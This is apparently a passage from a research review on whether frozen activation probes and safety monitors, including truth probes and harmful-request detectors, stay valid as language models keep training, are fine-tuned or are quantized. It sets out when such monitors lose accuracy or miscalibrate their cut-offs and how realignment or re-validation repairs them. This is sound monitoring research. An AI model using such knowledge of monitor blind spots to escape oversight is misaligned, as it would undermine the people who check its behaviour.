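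The first test used a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered ordinary loss curves, the clusters separated the digits by position, but carries made up at most 51 per cent of any cluster. With POLCA, the purest cluster was 97 per cent carries. The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000, and 35.5 per cent of the POLCA clusters had their breakthrough after that, but none of the ordinary loss clusters did. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

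Kangaslahti and colleagues date a "breakthrough" to the point where a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, even a gradual or noisy one, so the 35.5 per cent shows that some groups of examples had their main change late, but not how sudden the change was. Some of the plotted curves do drop sharply, but the paper doesn't compare these drops with what chance would produce.

POLCA would also be hard to run as an alarm, because it derives its directions and clusters from the completed run. It needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it only on small models. If large models also have this many small breakthroughs, an alarm for all of them would go off almost constantly. Researchers could limit it to groups of examples that involve factual claims, but nobody has tried this.

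### An early reorganization of Pythia's readout

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a more concentrated change when they studied the readout, the matrix that converts the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. Each token's score is the dot product of its row in the matrix and those activations.

To compare readouts over time, He and colleagues fitted a single sparse dictionary to 32 checkpoints. The dictionary is a large set of directions, called features, and a small share of them is enough to approximate any one row. A feature keeps its identity across checkpoints, but its direction and length can change. They then measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including how far the features rotated and how much their lengths changed. A window of training scored high only if all six were high there. Each window ended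 at about 3.2 times its starting step.

In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the window from step 512 to step 1,621 (0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training) stood out most.

Some window has to come first in any run, so He and colleagues estimated how high the scores would be by chance. They took the curve of each measure over time and shifted it by a random amount, moving the values that ran off the end back to the beginning. A measure that had peaked near step 1,000 might now peak near step 7,000. Because the six shifts were independent, each measure kept its own peaks and quiet periods, but any agreement between their timing was accidental. They did this 200 times and calculated

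p = (1 + number of shifted scores at least as high as the real one) / 201

For the two smaller models, p was 0.005, the lowest possible value, because no shifted score matched the real one. For the largest Pythia model, p was 0.04, because seven of the 200 shifted scores matched. In OLMo-2 7B, the best window was steps 9,000 to 28,000, but with a p of 0.12 it did not clearly stand out.

This null tests whether the six kinds of change coincide, not whether any of them is sudden, so a slow reorganization that affected all six would also pass. The p-values also appear to apply to one window at a time, although the procedure picks the best of 24 overlapping windows, so they somewhat overstate the evidence. The agreement between models is more convincing, as is the fact that 20 of the 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia gave the same window. The result is least certain for the largest model. When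 He and colleagues resampled its features 400 times, 222 samples gave the same window and 134 gave steps 9,000 to 28,000.

A truth probe reads activations before they reach the readout, so a change confined to the readout cannot affect its scores. Such a change can affect an alarm based on the model's answers. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a newly fitted linear probe could classify the subjects of simple sentences as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. An alarm based on those answers would have detected the distinction only when the model learned to express it, well after it was present in the activations.

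That moment also depends on the training settings. He and colleagues changed only the learning rate of the readout in models with 31 million parameters. Raising it made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap between probe and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

### Features followed across checkpoints

Researchers call a dictionary shared between checkpoints a crosscoder. Most crosscoders describe activations instead of weights. For each piece of text, the crosscoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, f, and reconstructs each checkpoint c from that list:

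activations at c ≈ W_c f + b_c

Column i of W_c is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, and b_c is a constant vector. If one of the features tracked truth, the angle between its columns at two checkpoints would estimate how far the truth direction had rotated, which users of a frozen probe need to know.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study grammar in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. Pythia's accuracy at matching verbs to subjects rose from about 50 per cent to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, and its middle-layer activations changed markedly over the same period. The readout window, roughly 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens, falls within this period and overlaps the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens over which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. However, Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints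 for their crosscoders by looking for these jumps, so the crosscoder results are not independent evidence that change is concentrated there.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which most features began to form around one point in training and more complex ones emerged later. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes a different division of pretraining by Li and colleagues, who used the geometry of activations to identify three phases: a warm-up, a phase of rising entropy and a phase of compression.

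The best-documented reorganization in Pythia came early in training and was mostly over before there was a useful truth probe to re-validate. When Ravfogel and colleagues fitted new probes to Pythia-6.9B, the probes were still at chance at step 1,000 and improved mostly after step 3,000.

Internal change continues afterwards. In OLMo-1B, accuracy on the grammar tests was mostly flat after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion. Individual features can also lose their role and regain it. Bayazit and colleagues took a Pythia feature that responds to the word piece "man" and compared its influence on the choice of verb at three checkpoints. The checkpoint at 1 billion tokens accounted for 52 per cent of the total influence, the one at 4 billion for 1 per cent and the one at 286 billion for 46 per cent.

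### Sudden reversals in OLMo3

The most abrupt late changes appeared in behavioural tests. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen and colleagues tested checkpoints of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 models and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Apertus models. All four were trained on far more data than the usual rule recommends for their size.

One test shows the model 32 solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next sum breaks the sequence, so the model gets it right only if it does the arithmetic instead of continuing the pattern. OLMo3-32B scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. They found it in all six of their prompting tests, even though the pretraining loss and scores on standard benchmarks looked stable.

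In another of these tests, the prompt contains about 100 facts about a historical figure without naming them. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B identified Hitler about 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on questions that required combining his identity with other knowledge, such as the name of his doctor, still swung between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints.

Scheduled checks can miss changes like these. Someone who tested OLMo3-32B on the sums at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens would have seen two nearly identical scores and missed the collapse between them. If a truth probe failed and recovered in the same way, a well-timed trigger would catch the failure when widely spaced checks did not.

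### What is true and what sounds true

One of the six tests concerns truth directly. The prompt contains plainly true claims and plainly false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", each with its correct label. The model must then label claims whose plausibility is misleading. Some are surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and others are common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. Performance rose and fell during pretraining, so the models were much more inclined at some checkpoints than at others to judge claims by whether they sound true.

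The models' answers could have changed while their representation of truth stayed the same. The labelled claims in the prompt fit two rules equally well, "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true". A model could represent both properties throughout training and change only which one it used to answer. A faithful truth probe would then keep working while the model's answers got worse. The truth direction could also have weakened or moved, in which case the probe would fail too. Wen and colleagues did not fit any probes, so their results cannot distinguish these cases. Testing a probe from a high-scoring checkpoint on the adjacent low-scoring one would distinguish them.

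A probe fitted only on obvious truths and obvious falsehoods has the same ambiguity, so any re-validation set should include surprising truths and common misconceptions as well as negated statements.

### Noise, metrics and the optimizer

The test has 494 questions, so its standard error is under 2 percentage points, and sampling error cannot explain a fall from 81 per cent to zero. Wen and colleagues repeated the test with four random selections of the solved examples. They scored it by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so a badly formatted reply could not count as a mistake. Scores on ten standard datasets showed no comparable swings across the same checkpoints.

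A second possibility is that the metric creates the jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 about abilities that seem to emerge suddenly. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and the model's chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 70 to 97 per cent. Its chance of getting all ten right rises from 3 to 74 per cent, which looks sudden on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers.

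To check whether a strict scoring threshold had created the sudden jumps, Wen and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. The jumps were still there, so the threshold had not created them.

The argument does apply to truth probes in another way. If a probe's scores for false statements lie close together just below the cut-off, a slow shift in the activations will turn nearly all of them into errors within a short time. The error count would then jump without a jump in AUC. When a probe fails suddenly, researchers should therefore check how its scores moved before concluding that the model went through a transition.

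The third check was whether the optimizer caused the hopping. Training can bounce from side to side across a narrow valley in the loss, and a test score might bounce with it. Wen and colleagues loaded a checkpoint of OLMo3-32B with its optimizer state and trained it for one more step. The probabilities hardly changed, even with a learning rate as large as 0.01. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the hopping but did not remove it.

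These results make step-to-step jitter an unlikely cause, but we can infer little about slower swings from a single step. At 8 million tokens per step, for instance, the score's collapse over 20 billion tokens would have taken 2,500 steps. Wen and colleagues suggest instead that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that which one prevails depends on the data in each stretch of training. In a small experiment on the sums, they selected pretraining data that had encouraged one behaviour or the other in the original run. Further training on each selection stabilized the model in the intended direction, which fits their explanation.

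The hops also differ from test to test. Across checkpoints, the correlation between scores on two collections of film reviews, both with flipped sentiment labels, was only 0.43. The correlation between sentiment and topic classification scores was near zero. A reorganization of the whole model should affect many tests at once, so this looks more like local changes that each matter for particular prompts.

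That counts against a general detector. Wen and colleagues tested seven measures of activations and gradients that can be computed without correct answers. One was the effective number of directions that the activations occupy, which is closely related to the spectral entropy used in grokking experiments. They correlated each measure with accuracy across checkpoints and kept the layer with the strongest correlation. The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 in absolute value, but a random baseline reached 0.4 when its best layer was selected in the same way. Because these comparisons used the level of each measure at a checkpoint, they leave open whether a sharp change in one of the measures would coincide with a hop.

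### Stable behaviour carried by changing neurons

A model's internals can also change while its behaviour stays the same. Barez and colleagues note that transitions in behaviour and internals need not happen together or be equally abrupt. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured an extreme case in OpenCoder-1.5B, which was trained largely to write programs. The study covers 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for" and the function "len", at 35 checkpoints between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion training tokens.

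For each element, Wilam identified its carriers, the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most strongly to it (7,373 of the 147,456 in the model's MLP blocks). Repeating the measurement at the same checkpoint with newly sampled prompts gave a set that overlapped the first by 84 per cent, so a difference of 16 per cent counts as noise.

Sixteen of the elements have places where Python's grammar largely determines what comes next, such as the colon after "for x in y". At those places, the loss stopped improving within the first 4 per cent of training, but the model's dependence on the carriers kept growing. At 4 billion tokens, removing the current carriers typically raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing a random set did. The typical difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training.

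The carriers kept changing throughout training for all 169 elements. Late in training, about 30 per cent of them still changed between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, after subtracting noise. Only 14 per cent of the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at the end. Removing that earlier set did not clearly do more damage than removing random neurons.

Wilam found no settling, and checked whether the method could have detected any by inserting artificial settling into the measured curves. The method detected 99 per cent of the abrupt cases at every point tested, up to 1.5 trillion tokens. It detected gradual settling up to 500 billion tokens but missed it entirely at 1 trillion and later.

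Linear probes identified the elements with about 99.8 per cent accuracy at three checkpoints, but the experiment does not show whether a probe frozen at an earlier checkpoint would still have worked at a later one. A probe that read the neurons directly would probably lose accuracy as its neurons dropped out of the set. Truth probes, however, usually read the running sum of activations. New neurons could write to that sum in the same direction as the ones they replaced, in which case the replacement would not affect the probe.

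Factual knowledge seems to move between neurons too. Wilam cites *Deconstructing Pre-training*, which attributed 906 facts to individual neurons in OLMo-7B. The most important 1 per cent of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2 per cent between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart.

The random-walk theory of Pashakhanloo and Koulakov explains only part of this. It predicts slower drift for inputs that the network sees often, but Wilam found no such relationship. The turnover also slowed over time, although the learning rate was constant. In the one layer whose weights Wilam measured, movement over 20,000 to 30,000 steps fell from 65 to 30 per cent of what a free random walk would produce. Of the neurons that left a set, 57 per cent later returned, compared with 17 per cent for similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time.

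So the weights appear to drift within a limited region. That would be better for a probe than unrestricted drift, which would eventually move a direction anywhere its symmetry allowed.

### Checkpoint spacing and the dating of changes

All these dates depend on which checkpoints the developers saved. Pythia's readout window contains only two of the checkpoints He and colleagues used, at steps 512 and 1,000, and the next is at step 2,000. The reorganization could have taken a hundred steps or more than a thousand. The width of the window doesn't show how long it took, because He and colleagues fixed that width in advance.

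*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) dates changes in a model's grasp of grammar to single checkpoints. These include steps 100, 350 and 1,250, and they become sparser up to step 30,800. If a change is dated to step 1,250 and the previous checkpoint is step 350, the change may have happened anywhere in the 900 steps between them. In OpenCoder, the gap between checkpoints grows from 1,000 steps early in training to 91,000 steps (about 380 billion tokens) near the end.

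Uneven spacing between checkpoints can make a transition appear where none happened. More carriers change between distant checkpoints than between close ones. Because training had ended, the last checkpoints of Wilam's run had only close neighbours to compare with, so twelve elements at first seemed to settle at 1.527 trillion tokens. This apparent settling disappeared once Wilam required comparisons at two different distances to agree. A trigger that compares each checkpoint with the one before it would have the same problem whenever the saving schedule changed.

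Unlike outside researchers, developers can save checkpoints at equal intervals, or run the detector and the probe test during training without saving anything.

### The dispute over how common transitions are

Researchers disagreed about how much transitions matter before most of these results appeared. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post accompanying Hoogland and colleagues' LLC experiments, describes in-context learning as emerging in "discrete, interpretable developmental stages". Critics replied in online discussions, including the comments on *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024).

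One critic argued that the stages are only roughly discrete and have a simpler explanation. Some abilities need two components, and neither is much use until the other exists. An induction head, for example, needs a previous-token head. The simple model of fine-tuning with loss ½(1 − uv)² behaves this way and produces an S-shaped curve without any of the special structure that singular learning theory describes.

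The same critic observed that known transitions seem to take up more than about 5 per cent of training on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 143,000 steps like Pythia's, 5 per cent of the logarithmic range is an increase of about 80 per cent in the number of steps, so a transition of that length starting at step 50,000 would last until about step 90,000. Induction heads fit this pattern, since they formed while the number of training tokens doubled. The critic expected the behaviours that matter for safety to emerge even less distinctly, learned across much of the network either gradually or through a huge number of tiny transitions that blur together.

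Developmental interpretability researchers accepted part of this. One distinguished dynamical transitions, which are easy to establish by observing training curves, from Bayesian transitions, which had not yet been established outside toy networks. He still thought it reasonable to be confident that Bayesian transitions exist.

He expected transitions to vary in size, with the largest being the easiest to find and the smallest so hard to see that they wouldn't overwhelm anyone. POLCA weakens this reply a little, because it suggests that finer tools will find many more small transitions. He also acknowledged that the programme could fail if, apart from a few large, obvious transitions, all those that matter for alignment are so small that finding them takes a great deal of computation.

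His best evidence was a prediction, derived from the free energy formula, that training would include stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. Hoogland and colleagues later found one such stage in their language model and two in their regression model. These changes were hard to see in the loss, and it is not obvious which other measurement anyone would have thought to track.

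Mode-hopping does not fit either side's account well. OLMo3-32B's score fell from 81 per cent to zero while the number of training tokens grew by less than 1 per cent, so some changes in large models are far faster than the critic's rule suggests. But the free energy formula describes a move towards solutions with lower loss as data accumulate, which does not obviously explain why a model would lose an ability and regain it 20 billion tokens later. Nobody has yet estimated the LLC across one of these hops.

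The critic's most practical objection was that researchers could have answered the same questions by testing the models' abilities directly at each checkpoint. Defenders of the theory reply that direct tests cover only what people have thought to measure. Both points apply to truth probes. Labelled statements directly test whether a frozen probe has gone stale, but they cannot detect substitution. An alarm that only triggered another test on the same kind of statements would have the same limit.

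## Frozen monitors after fine-tuning and continued training

Labelled examples can at least show how often ordinary training makes a frozen probe stale. Most such tests involve activation monitors, probes that run alongside a deployed model and flag inputs with some property, such as harmful requests. Companies often compress or fine-tune a model after fitting a monitor to it, so the monitor then reads activations from a different model.

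### Failure rates after quantization and fine-tuning

Duan ran the largest of these tests, using four linear monitors on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The monitors detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and whether a request that sounds unsafe really is. Duan fitted each monitor at six layers, on five random subsets of the training data, and then applied it unchanged to altered versions of the model.

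Five of the twelve alterations were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Three were LoRA fine-tunes for following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information. Another three were the same fine-tunes with the added weights merged into the original ones. The last was QLoRA, which trains LoRA weights on a model already quantized to four bits.

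Each cell is one combination of model, monitor, alteration, layer and data subset. The experiment had 2,520 cells instead of the planned 2,880 because three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma. Duan calls a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 a big drop, and a monitor unusable if its AUC ends up below 0.70.

| Alteration | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
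| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning holds for any cut-off for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07. Across that range, the rate of big drops stays below 7 per cent for quantization and above 35 per cent for every kind of fine-tuning. Unlike quantization, which is designed to preserve what the model computes, fine-tuning is meant to change it.

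Big drops were also much more common for some monitors than for others. Across all alterations, they occurred in 8 per cent of cells for the unsafe-request monitor, 21 per cent for high stakes, 36 per cent for harmful requests and 57 per cent for personal information. The personal-information figure may be so high because some of the fine-tunes trained the models to handle personal information differently. But fine-tuning on refusals left the unsafe-request monitor comparatively stable, so training on a behaviour doesn't always break the monitor for it.

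These percentages are less certain than the number of cells suggests. The 720 LoRA cells come from only six fine-tunes, three per model, and the merged versions reuse those fine-tunes. Duan's 95 per cent interval for the LoRA rate, 40 to 47 per cent, treats the cells as independent, so it understates how much the rate could differ for another model or set of training data.

The ranking of the monitors may not hold in other experiments either. The most stable monitor in Duan's benchmark, with a median loss of 0.005, uses XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also fitted probes on XSTest and then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on refusals. Their standard probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUC on the 3-billion-parameter model, and 0.08 on the 7-billion-parameter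 model after LoRA training on 256 examples.

None of Duan's four monitors is a truth probe. They detect properties of a prompt that are mostly apparent from its wording, whereas a truth probe applied to "The city of Lyon is in France" depends on facts stored in the model. Fine-tuning could affect a truth probe more, by changing those facts, or less, if the model uses its truth direction so widely that training tends to preserve it. The benchmark is good evidence that fine-tuning often makes linear probes stale, but it does not measure how often truth probes fail.

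### Errors at the cut-off

AUC can miss the failures that matter most to someone using a monitor. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's cut-off to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then froze both the probe and the cut-off. They ran 18 tests on 16 pairs of publicly released models, such as a base model and its chat version.

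The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the tests and fell by more than half in another. The largest increase, from 1.0 to 15.1 per cent, was between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two releases of the chat model, the probe's detection rate for harmful prompts fell from 74 to 37 per cent, although its AUC was still 0.973. Under Duan's criteria, which use only AUC, none of the 18 cases would count as stale.

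A uniform shift in the scores alone can produce errors this large without changing the AUC. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a cut-off that flags 1 per cent of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the cut-off is only 1.03 above the new mean and flags 15 per cent. Shire and Kim found that changes in the spread of the scores mattered too. Using both the new mean and the new standard deviation, they reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 per cent of the 63 cases for which they had registered predictions.

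Eight of the ten increases came from a group of tests in which Shire and Kim gave chat models plain text without chat formatting. The unfamiliar format, rather than the change in weights, may have caused some of the damage in these tests. In the other group, where chat models received their normal formatting, the rate at least doubled or halved in three of nine tests.

### Drift and erasure

To find out whether the information was still there, Duan fitted new probes on the altered models for 42 cells and calculated how much of the loss they recovered:

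recovery = (AUC of new probe − AUC of frozen probe) / (original AUC − AUC of frozen probe)

The median recovery in Duan's test was 0.981. Recovery would be 0.98 if, for example, an AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 and a new probe reached 0.948. The typical case was therefore drift, but the median may not reflect exceptions, and the test covered only 42 of the 768 cells in which Duan found a big drop.

Refitting recovered less in an experiment by Ravulapalli and Chadha, which followed one of their name-and-label probes while the model was trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a newly fitted probe reached 0.792 on the final checkpoint, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss might mean that the information was erased or that a linear probe at that layer could not read it.

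*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a clearer case of erasure. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with additional linear classifiers that rewarded it for keeping certain words from the preceding text readable in its activations. Newly fitted probes then detected the most frequent of these words with an AUC of 0.98. Dingeto removed the classifiers and continued ordinary training, which did not reward the model for keeping these words so readable. Newly fitted probes reached only 0.83 after 250 steps and 0.79 after 2,000 steps, close to the 0.77 for a model trained without the classifiers.

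This matters for truth probes because it suggests that a distinction survives further training only if it remains useful to the model. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, the truth direction existed because it lowered the loss. Fine-tuning on data where truth no longer helps prediction could remove that benefit.

### Realignment without labels

If the cause is drift, researchers can often repair a frozen probe without labelling anything. They run the same prompts through the old and new models and fit a map from the new activations to the old ones. A common way to do this is to choose the matrix A and vector c that minimize the sum over prompts x of

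‖A h_new(x) + c − h_old(x)‖²

The frozen probe then reads the mapped activations, and its score is

w·(A h_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)

This is an ordinary linear probe on the new model, with direction Aᵀw. Realignment therefore produces a new probe, but the old probe determines what it detects, so no labels are needed. If the only change was a rotation Q of the activations, the best A is the reverse rotation and the repair is exact.

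Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. The monitor did not need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111. For personal information, the AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 from its original 0.855, and realignment returned it to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs, which matched each new activation with an old one from a different prompt, made the probes much worse. This confirms that the repair depends on the correspondence between the two models.

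Duan counted a monitor as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC or if its AUC rose back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a monitor that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The averages for the personal information and harmful request monitors are much better than the standard requires, so its leniency probably matters little for those two.

Realignment restores the cut-off less reliably. Shire and Kim fitted two types of map in each of 27 cases, 18 between released models and nine after their own LoRA fine-tunes. The false-alarm rate was off its 1 per cent target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a regression map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. In the nine tests where they also chose a new cut-off by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model, the average rate came to within 2 per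 cent of the target. The equivalent for a truth probe would be to reset the cut-off using statements known to be false.

Because realignment needs no labels, the prompts can include cases that nobody can judge, which might help against substitution. In the toy network, substitution moved true statements from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and false ones from (−1, 0) to (−1, −1), and only the second activation then tracked truth. A map fitted only on these statements could weight both activations equally. The false claim that the diamond is in the vault would then score zero, as it did with a newly fitted probe. The prompts could also include that claim, which the old model represented as false, at (−1, 0), and the new model places at (1, −1). The only linear map that fits all three cases uses only the second activation, so the realigned probe would classify the claim correctly.

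This works only if the old model represented the truth of such claims and the old probe detected it, which nobody can check. Realignment also preserves the old model's mistakes. If further training teaches the model that a claim is false, the pair for that claim still pushes the map towards scoring it as true. A few such pairs among thousands would make little difference, but the problem grows the more the model has learned since the probe was fitted.

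Another approach is to build probes that are less sensitive to rotation. Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its angular distance from a set of anchors instead of by its raw activations. Rotating the activations together leaves these angles unchanged. With one version of the method, the average loss on the 3-billion-parameter model stayed below 0.05 in every setting, compared with 0.08 to 0.10 for standard probes. Another version made staleness worse on the 7-billion-parameter model. The remaining loss suggests that fine-tuning does more than rotate the activations.

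### Predicting which monitors will fail

Duan also trained models to predict how much AUC each monitor would lose, which is the closest published work to a re-validation trigger. The predictions use only information available before anyone tests the updated model. This includes the type of update, the monitor and layer, the probe's original accuracy, and geometric measurements on the old model, such as the distance between the average activations of the two classes.

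Simple lookup tables already predict monitors' losses fairly well. For example, a table could predict a monitor's loss after a LoRA update from its average loss after earlier LoRA updates. Duan compared the best learned predictor with the best of eight such tables, using the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. Each of the four tests left out part of the data during training and made predictions for that part. Duan decided in advance that the predictor would count as successful if it improved the correlation by at least 0.05 in at least two tests.

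| Left out during training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |

The predictor passed three of the four tests but failed the one across models. The benchmark has only two models, so in that test the predictor was trained on only one. Anyone who wants predictions for a model outside the benchmark faces the same problem, so this result is the most important of the four for practical use.

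Two of the larger gains may also be inflated. When Duan left out a LoRA update, the merged version of the same fine-tune stayed in the training data, and the two versions damaged almost exactly the same cells. The same overlap occurs when the whole LoRA family is left out. A flexible predictor can identify a cell from its other features and reproduce that cell's loss in the merged version, while a lookup table has to use a broader average. Leaving out both versions together would be a stricter test.

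Even a moderately good ranking is useful for deciding what to test first. If there is time to re-validate only 30 per cent of the cells, choosing them by predicted risk finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the simpler methods do. Duan presents the predictor as a way to set priorities and says it should not replace testing.

Unlike a trigger, it uses no inputs from the training run. It would make the same prediction for two LoRA fine-tunes of the same type even if one had barely changed the model and the other had reorganized it, and it cannot identify the step at which a probe became stale. A natural next experiment would test whether adding a training signal, such as the height of a peak in the gradient or a jump in the LLC, improves the predictions. Duan's benchmark is too small for this because it contains only eight separate fine-tuning runs (three LoRA and one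 QLoRA for each model), and a training signal would have just one value per run.

Shire and Kim tested a check that does respond to the new model. It runs stored harmless prompts through the model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the frozen probe's scores, and estimates the new false-alarm rate by assuming the scores are normally distributed. It raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or halved. Across 156 combinations of model pair, data set and layer, the check flagged 92 per cent of the cases where the rate had actually changed that much and correctly cleared 90 per cent of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged 2 per cent of the cases with such a change.

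Few of the transition detectors have comparable figures for both missed failures and false alarms. However, the check needs prompts already known to be harmless and a pass through the updated model, so running it takes much of the work that re-validation would. Counting how many of the stored prompts exceed the cut-off worked about equally well.

### Linear probes and continued training

A trigger for re-validating probes would be most useful in long training runs. Dingeto found that linear probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, for all three random seeds. Dingeto restored their original performance with an affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) fitted on about 7,000 pairs of unlabelled activations.

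The same kind of map also worked between networks trained from different seeds, in all six pairings. Dingeto examined three of the nine maps more closely, one between checkpoints and two between seeds. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 directions. So the constant-loss rotations that singular learning theory cannot detect would explain only part of the damage.

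The networks were probably very small. Dingeto does not say which ones the drift test used, but its three seeds and six pairings match experiments on transformers with eight layers and 256 activations per token. These networks were trained on short stories made from templates, and the probes identified details such as which of 12 places a story had mentioned. Training in those experiments lasted about 3,000 steps, so 1,500 more is substantial. Dingeto gives no accuracy figures for the steps in between, so the decline could have been gradual or sudden.

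By contrast, the probes that Liu and colleagues used to predict whether OLMo-3 7B would solve a problem kept an AUC near 0.75 over more than a million steps. Their results also make it possible to compare frozen probes with newly fitted ones, as proposed for the toy truth model.

| Tested at step | AUC of probe frozen at step 200,000 | AUC of newly fitted probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.735 | 0.749 | 0.014 |
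| 600,000 | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.025 |
| 800,000 | 0.763 | 0.789 | 0.026 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.022 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.738 | 0.767 | 0.029 |
| 1,400,000 | 0.741 | 0.771 | 0.030 |

The gap grows slowly and without jumps, which is consistent with slight drift in the frozen probe. A second model, Apertus-8B, shows a similar pattern. A probe from step 400,000 was 0.010 behind a new one at step 800,000 and 0.043 behind at the end of training. However, the checkpoints were 200,000 steps apart, so these tests would miss any failure that began and ended between two checkpoints, as the reversals in OLMo3-32B did.

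The type of probe explains much of the difference from Dingeto's result. Liu and colleagues used transformer probes, which can combine several signs of difficulty and do not depend on a single direction. They also tried a linear method, fitting one regression per layer on OLMo-3 at step 800,000, but its average AUC at that checkpoint was only 0.58. They did not report its performance on later checkpoints, and such a test would have shown little because the AUC was already close to the chance level of 0.5.

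A third type of probe failed, while the transformer probe kept working over the same training steps. This third type uses LoRA to adapt the language model into a predictor, so it depends on the exact weights it was trained with. The AUC of the version from step 200,000 fell from 0.67 to 0.57 by the last checkpoint. Both types were used on the same model over the same steps, so a detector that monitored only the model could not have shown which one needed replacing.

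The probes also detect different properties. A probe can partly recognize a hard problem from its wording, but it cannot use that shortcut to recover one of 12 places from the activations at a later, fixed sentence. A truth probe seems closer to Dingeto's case, because it is usually linear, reads one layer and has to detect something the wording alone does not settle. But truth probes are mostly used on large models late in training, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so neither result is a safe basis for predicting how a truth probe would perform.

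A frozen probe can also become less accurate than a newly fitted one without losing any accuracy itself. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the error of newly fitted probes on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining. If a probe from step 10,000 still had an error of 0.286 at the end of that stage, it would pass a re-validation against its original error, even though a new probe would have about half the error.

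### The timing of the failures

None of these experiments included a transition detector, so they cannot directly show whether probes failed during transitions. Duan compared the models only before and after each update. The few measurements taken during training give some indirect evidence.

In the reinforcement-learning run that Ravulapalli and Chadha studied, the frozen probe was less accurate at each successive checkpoint they tested. The gap in the OLMo-3 results also widened slowly. Both patterns suggest gradual drift, for which regular checks would be enough. However, widely spaced checkpoints can make a series of small jumps look smooth.

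Faster damage appeared just after a change in the training data or objective. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model on three data sets and tested the frozen probe after 25, 100 and 400 steps. They had predicted that damage would never decrease with more training, but it was greatest at 25 steps on all three data sets, though each had only one run. With a set of safety examples, the false-alarm rate missed its target by a typical factor of 10 after 25 steps and 4.6 after 100. Dingeto's word probes likewise lost most of their accuracy in the first 250 of 2,000 steps after the removal of the extra classifiers.

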